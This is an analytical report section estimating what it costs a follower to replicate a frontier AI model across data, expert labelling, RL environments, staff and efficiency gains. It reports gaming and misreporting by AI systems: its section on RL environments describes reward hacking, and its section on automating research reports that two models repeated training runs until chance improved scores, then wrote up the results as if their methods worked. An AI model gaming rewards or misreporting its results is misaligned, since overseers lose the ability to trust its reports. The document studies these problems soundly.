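Whether 22 trillion tokens is enough depends on the size of the model. Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and training text, recommended about 20 tokens per weight. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. That is roughly 400 tokens per active weight, the same as DeepSeek-V3. If the running example used all its 5×10^26 operations for pre-training at that ratio,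 it would have about 456 billion active weights and need 183 trillion tokens, eight times the K2-Horizon corpus.

A follower could manage with less data. Developers favor high ratios of training tokens to weights partly because a smaller model is cheaper to serve, which matters little to an actor with few users. Kandpal and Raffel also cite research in which models were trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality. Four passes over 22 trillion tokens make 88 trillion, enough to use the example's whole compute budget on a model with about 950 billion active weights. Such a model would be expensive to run, but its developer would not have to buy any text.

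Synthetic text is also cheap. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model that has 32 billion active weights takes about 6.4×10^23 operations, which costs less than $4 million at 10% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Filtering and discarded text would raise the cost, but even a tenfold increase would leave it under 5% of the cost of an $800 million training run. Obtaining ordinary web text and code is therefore not a barrier for anyone who can afford the compute.

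### What the text would cost at wages

Kandpal and Raffel ask what developers would pay if people had to write all this text for them. They assume that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The price per word is then about a fifth of a cent:

$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021

At about three-quarters of an English word per token, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens come to $24 billion. Counting each token as a full word raises the total to $32 billion, nearly 6,000 times the reported cost of the model's training run. Kandpal and Raffel found that the text used to train 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 was worth at least ten times as much as the training. For three of the ten companies they examined, the text would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

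Both assumptions are meant to keep the cost estimate low. Thirty words a minute is a typing speed that leaves no time for thought or research. By the same method, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

The result is still far too high as an estimate of what a follower must spend. People wrote the text for other reasons, and copying a page doesn't use it up, so the same page can train any number of models. The price of a license can be unrelated to the cost of writing the text. The method also assigns every word the same value, whether it comes from a textbook or an advertisement. At these wages, writing 10 trillion tokens would cost about $16 billion, but generating that much synthetic text would cost only a few million dollars.

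Kandpal and Raffel mainly argue about what developers owe writers. They also discuss objections, including that people who learn from a blog post don't owe its author a share of their later earnings, and that a duty to pay writers would leave only the wealthiest companies able to train large models. Such a duty would be a barrier to replication only for developers that obey the law.

### Licensed archives

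Some data owners already get paid. Kandpal and Raffel list licensing deals from 2023 and 2024 with publishers such as The Atlantic, Vox Media and Wiley, and with the platforms Reddit and Shutterstock. Much other material has never been on the public web. Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, points to the private files of companies, universities and governments, and to Anthropic's project to scan books.

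Forecasts of what labs will spend on data differ widely. Depue expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays an apparently older forecast in which OpenAI's data costs fall from $500 million a year to $200 million. Spending has since risen. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, gives rough estimates of more than $10 billion in spending across all labs that year, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority.

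Licensing data makes a model more expensive, but an owner can license the same archive to several developers unless it has promised exclusivity. There are also free alternatives for general text, such as Common Corpus and the Common Pile, which contain only public-domain text and text whose creators allow reuse. An archive is a serious barrier only if it holds knowledge that the follower needs and can't find elsewhere, such as a drug company's records of failed experiments.

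### Expert-written examples and preference data

Specialists such as lawyers and doctors write many of the example answers for post-training. They also judge which answers are better, and developers use these judgements, called preference data, to train the model to favor the kind of answer people prefer. Specialized suppliers recruit and manage these workers.

| Supplier | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
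| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million |
| Surge AI | Mid-2025 | Over $1 billion a year |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Mercor | June 2026 | Over $2 billion, annualized |

The figures for Scale and Surge come from SiliconANGLE (2025), and Mercor's annualized figure comes from Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. The figure for Mercor's half-year revenue comes from a financial document that The Information obtained, as relayed by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from AI model developers. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so a follower that spent $10 million at Mercor would get about 67,000 hours of work from experts who earn $100 an hour.

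The $10 billion estimate for 2025 may be too high. Scale expected $2 billion in revenue that year, Surge was earning more than $1 billion, and Mercor took in less than $614 million, for a total of perhaps $4 billion. However, smaller suppliers, licenses and the labs' own data teams may make up the difference.

Kang argues in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data costs more than compute in post-training. This is plausible for a small run, since the $294,000 of compute behind DeepSeek-R1's post-training would pay for fewer than 3,000 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. But it isn't true of research and development as a whole, since OpenAI alone spent about as much on R&D compute in 2024 as all labs may have paid these three suppliers in 2025.

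Newcomers can buy this work too. Mercor's customers include young labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), lists open-model developers among the companies adopting its services. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor is also seeking Chinese model developers as clients. Palazzolo writes in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that such suppliers seem to have no lasting advantage over one another. Jai Das, whose firm invests in Mercor, told Riley that it has built "something hard to replicate", but even if he is right, that doesn't protect the labs that buy from Mercor.

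Followers can also avoid much of this work. Kandpal and Raffel mention OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that volunteers wrote for training. AI models can also supply both examples and judgements. K2-Horizon's flagship used 330 billion tokens in its supervised training. People writing 30 words a minute would need about 140 million hours to produce that much text. The team released programs that can regenerate its post-training data. For the two mid-sized models in its small range, it built preference data from the models' own outputs to train them not to repeat themselves. Developers can also train on the answers of a rival's stronger model, which may be cheaper still.

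The Chinese market suggests that followers spend much less on outside experts. Osawa reports in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that the supplier had $30 million in orders. Chinese labs may do more of the work in-house, so this figure doesn't measure all their spending. But they have stayed within months of the frontier without a supplier on the scale of Surge or Mercor, as far as outsiders can tell.

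### RL environments

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated workplace where a model practises during training. The environment determines what the model can do, such as run code or click buttons, and what happens when it does. Each task adds a prompt that sets a goal and a grader that checks whether the model reached it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups about how developers build and use these environments.

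For example, a developer might copy a holiday-rental site and fill it with invented listings. In the prompt, the developer asks the model for the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a certain city on certain dates, and the grader compares the model's answer with the correct one. One such site can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one, such as fixing a bug in a program, which the grader checks by running tests.

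| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT agent. Two hundred such copies would cost only $4 million. More than 35 companies sell training environments.

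The harder part is checking the environments. A model that finds a way to score well without doing the task will learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In a coding task, it might look up the solution online or find a later version of the program in which the bug is already fixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to rule this out. Another interviewee complained that most developers of website copies use AI to produce buggy sites that are useless for training.

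The difficulty has to be right too. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts, because it learns by comparing successes with failures. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^64

A model that solves a task on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but a model that solves it on 0.5% of attempts has only a 27% chance. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so a second expert sometimes tries it without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task and need a harder one. A stock of tasks therefore loses value as the model improves.

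Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay for good tasks because poor ones waste expensive computing. It puts the computing cost at $2,400 per task, assuming five training runs, each with 64 attempts totalling 32 million tokens at $15 per million. Mechanize sells environments, so it gains if labs accept this argument. The $15 also looks more like a price for customers than a lab's own cost. At $3 per million tokens, the total would be $480, and an expensive task would be harder to justify.

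The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Barber and Denain note that this is small compared with spending on compute, since OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2026 was about $19 billion.

Followers can start with open collections of environments. The company Prime Intellect runs a hub where anyone can share them. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes the hub as part of an effort to give startups the kind of infrastructure that only big labs have had. Barber and Denain list research tasks, textbook questions and copies of well-known benchmarks among the environments that Prime Intellect has offered to pay for. The K2-Horizon team released software for generating new tasks. These resources don't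 guarantee that thousands of tasks are sound, and a follower may need many months of work to make sure they are. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications before Mercor bought the startup in July 2026.

### Copying a benchmark without the skill

A developer can cheaply raise a model's score on a public benchmark by building training environments that closely resemble it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward in training, and a benchmark tests only a small part of the skill it is supposed to measure. Suppose a job consists of 100 kinds of task, a benchmark covers ten of them, and a model succeeds 40% of the time on each kind. If the developer trains the model only on those ten until it succeeds 80% of the time, and its performance on the other 90 doesn't change, its benchmark score doubles but its success rate across the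 whole job rises only to 44%.

Skills learned in training usually transfer to other tasks to some extent, but how much depends on the skill. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them doesn't transfer well to other abilities. Tests used for grading also don't show which of the many passing programs a good engineer would choose. Removing benchmark questions from the training data prevents the model from memorizing the answers, but it can still practise on very similar tasks.

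Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of benchmarks. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it but largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. This is only one team's experience, but it illustrates how a follower's benchmark scores can make replication look cheaper than it is, especially when the goal is broad and reliable ability.

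### Records of real use

Companies with many users can see which tasks people bring to the model, where it fails and which of its answers they correct. Barber and Denain say that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks. One of their interviewees said that making good tasks requires knowing "how people are actually using these tools".

A follower has few ways to buy this knowledge. It can form partnerships, as Anthropic has with the biology software company Benchling and OpenAI has with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create tasks. But a follower has less to offer them, and some companies resist AI agents. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site.

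Public datasets of user conversations are tiny compared with the traffic that AI companies handle. WildChat contains about a million conversations that users agreed to share. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, WildChat would equal about four seconds of that traffic. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses part of this data advantage, because customers who run the model elsewhere don't send the developer their requests.

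Nobody outside the labs has measured how much usage records improve a model, and privacy promises limit what a lab may do with them. The advantage these records give probably matters most to a company that wants to replace Claude or ChatGPT in ordinary offices. An actor that wants a model for its own purposes can learn from its own use.

### What data adds to the bill

If five companies spent $10 billion on data in 2025, they spent an average of $2 billion each. That is about half of Anthropic's $4.1 billion R&D compute spending that year, and about a fifth of OpenAI's, if OpenAI spent half of the $19 billion projected for 2026. At those ratios, the running example's development programme of $3.5 billion to $8.3 billion would need another $700 million to $4 billion for data. The lower end is more plausible for a follower, which can use public text, generate many of its examples and buy tasks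 without exclusive rights, so that other buyers share the cost.

Data makes replication noticeably more expensive but rarely keeps out a developer that can already pay for the compute. Usage records and well-checked training environments are the exceptions, because money alone doesn't produce them quickly. They mainly delay a follower that wants to match a leading model across many kinds of work.

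For an actor that wants one skill, ten thousand tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million at ordinary prices. How easily the actor can build a training environment depends largely on whether a computer can check the results. In programming and much of hacking, software can check within minutes whether an attempt worked, so a developer can also generate and grade tasks automatically. In laboratory biology, a reliable check may require an experiment lasting days or weeks. An actor without a laboratory and people who can judge the results can't build a comparable environment, however much it spends in this market.

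## Judging how far skilled staff are a barrier

"Talent" in AI can mean good judgement about which ideas to try, or the engineering skill to keep a very large training run going at a reasonable speed. Judgement matters because even the largest labs can run only a limited number of big experiments. Both kinds of talent depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and struggle to explain afterwards.

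Engineers' work changes as clusters grow because hardware failures become more frequent. If each chip failed once in five years on average, DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips would produce a failure about every 21 hours, and the 185,000 chips in the running example would produce one every 14 minutes. Engineers can restart the smaller run by hand. The larger run needs software that detects failures and recovers from them automatically, and few people have had a cluster that large to test it on. Practice makes a large difference, as CoreWeave showed by becoming much faster at setting up new hardware by the end of 2025.

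### What nuclear weapons suggest about know-how

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), a classic study of tacit knowledge, draws on designers' recollections and the history of how nuclear weapons spread. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives the study's definitions. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps can't be, so it has to pass at least partly from person to person.

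In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that the design work at Los Alamos was too simple to be worth his time. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and nobody passed on the skills, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work.

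An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite, at least for design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they never had to build it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what else a country needs, including specialists in materials and electronics and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Some of the skill therefore belongs to organizations, so hiring a few individuals may not transfer it.

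Training a frontier model is somewhat like designing a nuclear weapon, in that papers describe the recipe that worked but seldom the settings that failed, and few people have worked on the largest runs. But much of what an AI engineer knows ends up in code, which others can copy exactly if its owner publishes it, as the K2-Horizon team did. Engineers also find out quickly whether a change to a training run has helped, and they can rehearse at small scale for a tiny fraction of the full cost, which weapons designers could not do with a nuclear explosion. "Uninvention" also requires people to stop doing the work, and many organizations are training large models now. The nuclear case is therefore more useful for explaining why a newcomer's first very large run might go badly than for judging whether the newcomer could ever succeed.

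### What staff cost

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American labs pay about twice as much even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for the biggest stars. Meta allegedly offered packages of $100 million to lure top researchers from OpenAI.

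These are individual salaries. The total bill for staff is much smaller than the bill for compute at the two followers whose accounts are public, as a breakdown by Epoch AI shows:

| Company and period | Staff | Share of all expenses | Compared with R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Up to $2.9 billion | Up to 30% | Up to 71% |
| MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | $48 million | 15% | 34% |
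| Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 | $72 million | 23% | 39% |

Anthropic's figure is a maximum for staff costs because it also includes other costs. All three figures include stock-based pay and the cost of staff who have nothing to do with research.

The accounts also give a rough idea of team size. If the average employee cost $150,000 a year, MiniMax's staff spending would cover about 430 people and Z.ai's about 960. Anthropic's $2.9 billion would cover 2,900 people at $1 million each, or more if the average is lower. A follower can evidently build competitive models with hundreds of people.

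Even at American salaries, 430 people paid $1 million each would cost $430 million a year, about an eighth of the $3.5 billion at the low end of the range for the running example's development programme. An actor that can afford the compute can therefore afford the salaries, but it may still fail to find enough suitable people who are willing to come.

### What high pay shows about scarcity

Epoch AI argues that a salary of $30 million isn't necessarily evidence that a few people can do what nobody else can. It could instead reflect what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. This happens when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace that person. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but most people don't know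 who came second.

AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and a researcher's improvement to the underlying model can reach all of them. Limited compute also makes it hard to make up for less skilled researchers by hiring more of them. In one illustration, a lab can run only ten large experiments at once, and a star researcher gets useful insights from three of them while a very good one gets useful insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights.

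A skilled researcher is worth more to a lab that spends more on exploration. In the running example, a leader that spends $7.5 billion on exploration would gain $75 million from a researcher whose choices make that spending 1% more productive. MiniMax spent about $109 million on exploration, so the same researcher would be worth about $1.1 million to it. American labs could therefore outbid Chinese ones by a wide margin even if their researchers were no better.

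Pay also reflects things other than research ability. Many top researchers manage teams, and some know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. For a follower, that knowledge could be worth more than the person's talent. If a recruit's knowledge let the follower skip 5% of the leader's $7.5 billion of exploration, it would save $375 million, far more than a $100 million pay offer. Epoch AI adds that labs may misjudge how much researcher quality matters, and that competition between them may push pay above what the work is worth to society.

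High pay is weak evidence that a follower needs the small group of people the leading labs hire, although it is good evidence that those labs compete fiercely for them. Their judgement is most valuable when nobody knows what will work, and a follower trying to reach a level that others have already reached faces that uncertainty less often.

An actor's staff also affects its budget, because a few famous researchers can attract a great deal of capital. FutureSearch's *Which AI Researchers Have the Most Valuable Skills?* reports that Ilya Sutskever's company was worth $5 billion after its first funding round in 2024, Mira Murati's $12 billion in 2025 and Yann LeCun's $4.5 billion in 2026. Murati and LeCun raised money primarily on their names. A company's valuation is much larger than the cash it has raised, so these companies could not necessarily pay for a frontier model.

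### How know-how leaves the leading labs

People take know-how with them when they change jobs. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, for example, but Epoch AI points out that others move to labs with more compute. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers also share news informally, which probably helps labs clustered around San Francisco more than distant ones.

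Over the long run, AI researchers have moved out of universities and into industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues tracked 42,000 of them over two decades by linking their publications to American employment records. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001, and large established firms increasingly attract the best paid. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, so public papers contain a shrinking share of what AI researchers learn.

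Labs keep some of their research knowledge secret. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't check how useful the information would have been, but Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could learn from it.

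Rivals can sometimes work out a method without being told its details. An academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in seven months, knowing only the general design from the company's public statements. DeepMind didn't publish the detailed architecture, training techniques or loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training) until the day the academics published their own model, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI reads RoseTTAFold's score on a standard test as 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much compute, so the missing know-how may not explain the whole difference.

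This is strong evidence that a good small team can reconstruct ideas from hints. But RoseTTAFold trained on only 64 chips for four weeks, so it is weak evidence about large-scale engineering. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 1.4×10^21 operations, and the running example needs about 360,000 times as many.

Reasoning models are a closer comparison. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented OpenAI's approach within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If that is true, knowing the idea was enough for a company that already had the engineers, software and chips. A newcomer would still have had to assemble all three.

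### Whether AI can replace the missing staff

A newcomer might use AI to make up for a shortage of experts. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did the post-training with a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI sells these models and so has an interest in praising them, but independent tests also show that they are good at engineering, though they are much less impressive at deciding what to do.

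*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. At similar training times, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

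Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, then wrote up the results as if their methods worked. Owen and Bye had to check everything themselves. An organization without experts would have had trouble noticing the problem.

A follower mostly copies known methods, so the test is more relevant to replication where the AI model already knew the method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are newer and had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Knowing the method was not enough to match the original result, although the test covered only one method and used a small budget.

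Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both of the papers they produced received clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

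The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues still consider the work unambiguously poor.

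METR's results from November 2026 are more favorable to AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. If the trend continued, the task length would reach a full working month (about 167 hours) within ten months.

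That trend comes mainly from tasks whose results a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models may also do worse on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

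A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows a similar division of labor. Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits human researchers with Muon, a new training method that cut training time by 21%. AI's successes include code for one of AlphaFold's calculations that ran more than 15% better than the best human version. Experts found the AI's strategy similar to what the best people were already doing, "but executed better".

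*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speedup. But Anthropic already had skilled researchers to direct the AI and check its work, plus internal models that nobody else can use, so its experience doesn't show that AI would help as much at a company without such researchers.

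AI also does not remove the need for chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence that extra research labor can speed up progress without immediately hitting a shortage of compute, though he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. For now, AI lets a small expert team do the engineering of a larger one. It is a poor substitute for the experts who choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong, but given the pace METR measured, this assessment should be retested every few months.

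### Who is short of people

Staff are not the main obstacle for established Chinese labs. Their models support Anthropic's view that they have the talent but lack the compute. Universities can also produce capable researchers, but they can't afford a frontier training run and lose many of those researchers to companies that can.

Skilled staff are a more serious limit for a wealthy state or a large company with no AI laboratory. It can pay the salaries, but it needs an experienced core team before it can judge whom else to hire, which AI-generated results to trust, or why a large training run is failing. Lacking such a team will probably delay it by years but not stop it. The Abu Dhabi university behind K2-Horizon, for example, trained a large model far from the main centres of AI research. xAI trained Grok 4 about two years after it was founded in 2023, but it had an unusually rich founder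 and easy access to American engineers.

A state under sanctions has a harder time because many foreign experts can't or won't work there, and it usually lacks chips too. A criminal group would have to recruit hundreds of people and keep the project secret for years. Even if it had $800 million and could rent the chips, a lack of skilled staff could still stop it from training the running example from scratch.

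The same group would need far fewer people to add one skill to an open-weight model. Published software covers much of the engineering, and AI can do some of the rest. The group would still need someone who understands reinforcement learning well enough to spot when the model is cheating, and someone who knows the skill well enough to write and check the tasks.

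## Allowing for efficiency gains over time

Every estimate so far for the running example assumes today's chips and methods. Toner points out that a fixed capability gets cheaper to reach each year while the frontier gets more expensive. If the cost of a frontier training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and the cost of a fixed capability falls threefold a year, then in twelve months the final run for a new frontier model will cost $2.8 billion. The final run for a model as good as the $800 million example will cost only $267 million. People who call withholding weights futile tend to cite the falling cost of matching an existing model, while people who defend it tend to cite the rising cost of reaching the frontier.

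The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has been falling for years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, equivalent to a fall by a factor of 3.2 each year.

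### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the link between money and capability with two functions, one inside the other:

performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts those operations into a better model and improves as developers find better algorithms. An improvement in either function lets an actor reach a given level of performance for less money (the access effect) or a higher level for the same money (the performance effect).

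One illustration involves a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At first, none of them can train a model with a new Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so, then the company, and finally the individual or research group. By then, the two richer actors have moved well past X.

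The illustration has no numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the large investor spends $800 million on a training run, the company $80 million and the research group $800,000. If their budgets stay fixed and training costs fall threefold a year, the company reaches X 2.1 years after the large investor, and the research group 6.3 years after. When the research group reaches X, the large investor can train a model that would have cost $800 billion at the time X first appeared.

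In this model, developers always reach a capability in the same order, so Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to be the first to encounter most dangerous capabilities. Those investors also decide whether to publish a model's weights, which gives everyone else its capabilities immediately, or make them wait. In the meantime, they can use their better models for defense, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

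There are exceptions. A developer may not notice what its model can do until many people have access to it. Some dangerous skills may also first appear in specialized models that need little compute to train, such as an early version of AlphaFold, which took only about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. If a skill has a ceiling beyond which better models are no more useful, followers eventually catch up and the leader loses its advantage for defense. Even without a ceiling, a better model may not be enough for defense in fields that favor the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very good protein model that can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

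The illustration also assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop all three assumptions. Actors who can use published or stolen weights don't have to wait at all. Dropping the other two assumptions favors the leaders, who keep some of their best methods secret and raise their spending faster than anyone else.

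If frontier spending grows faster than costs fall, withholding weights keeps a small actor from each new generation of models for longer than from the one before, even though each existing model gets cheaper to replicate. For example, if costs fall threefold a year, an actor with $10 million waits 4.0 years to match an $800 million model, but 5.1 years to match a $2.8 billion model released a year later.

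### How fast chips and methods improve

Hardware savings come more slowly than software savings. According to Pilz and colleagues, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is growth of 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI's more recent figure, cited earlier, is 1.49 times a year. Renters don't always get this gain. H100 rents rose during 2026, and a rise from $2 to October's $2.74 an hour cancels between three and four months of software gains, if software improves threefold a year.

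Software progress means better algorithms and better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to measure it from existing models. One is to pick a level of capability and see how quickly the compute used to reach it fell. The other is to fit a statistical formula that relates capability to compute and release date.

Most later work starts from a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues applied the statistical method to hundreds of language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance fell by a factor of about three each year. A recalculation with newer data gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. In 2025, studies by Whitfill and colleagues, by Scher, and by Ho and colleagues gave central estimates ranging from 3 to 16 times a year.

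These ranges are wide because developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date within a few years. With so few data points, comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year. A weakness of the statistical method is that it may assume all labs have equally good techniques at any given date. Whitfill has argued that, without this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's estimates. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

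Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can train old and new designs themselves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public text collections and representative public training recipes, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, 10^19 operations, six years of better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest text and recipe improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year.

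That is about 15-fold over the six years, although multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when combining several improvements to a small model. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Developers often announce such savings one at a time, and multiplying them can exaggerate the total several-fold.

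Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is low. Their models were too small to benefit from some methods, and they did not test synthetic data or text written by experts. They also left out post-training, which has produced much of the progress of the past two years. The Epoch AI essay tries to include post-training, and its guess is that software becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. It describes the evidence for any particular number as poor. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the essay describes a gain that large as hard to explain by the differences between their algorithms.

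### How long the delay lasts

For an actor with a fixed budget of $10 million, the running example costs 80 times too much, so the earlier formula for the delay becomes:

years = log(80) ÷ log(annual improvement)

The cost reaches $10 million after 4.0 years if it falls threefold a year, or after 1.9 years if it falls tenfold a year. The table applies each published rate to the example, first with software progress alone and then with chips that also improve by a factor of 1.49 a year.

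| Estimate | Method | Software gain per year | Years to $10 million, software only | With cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
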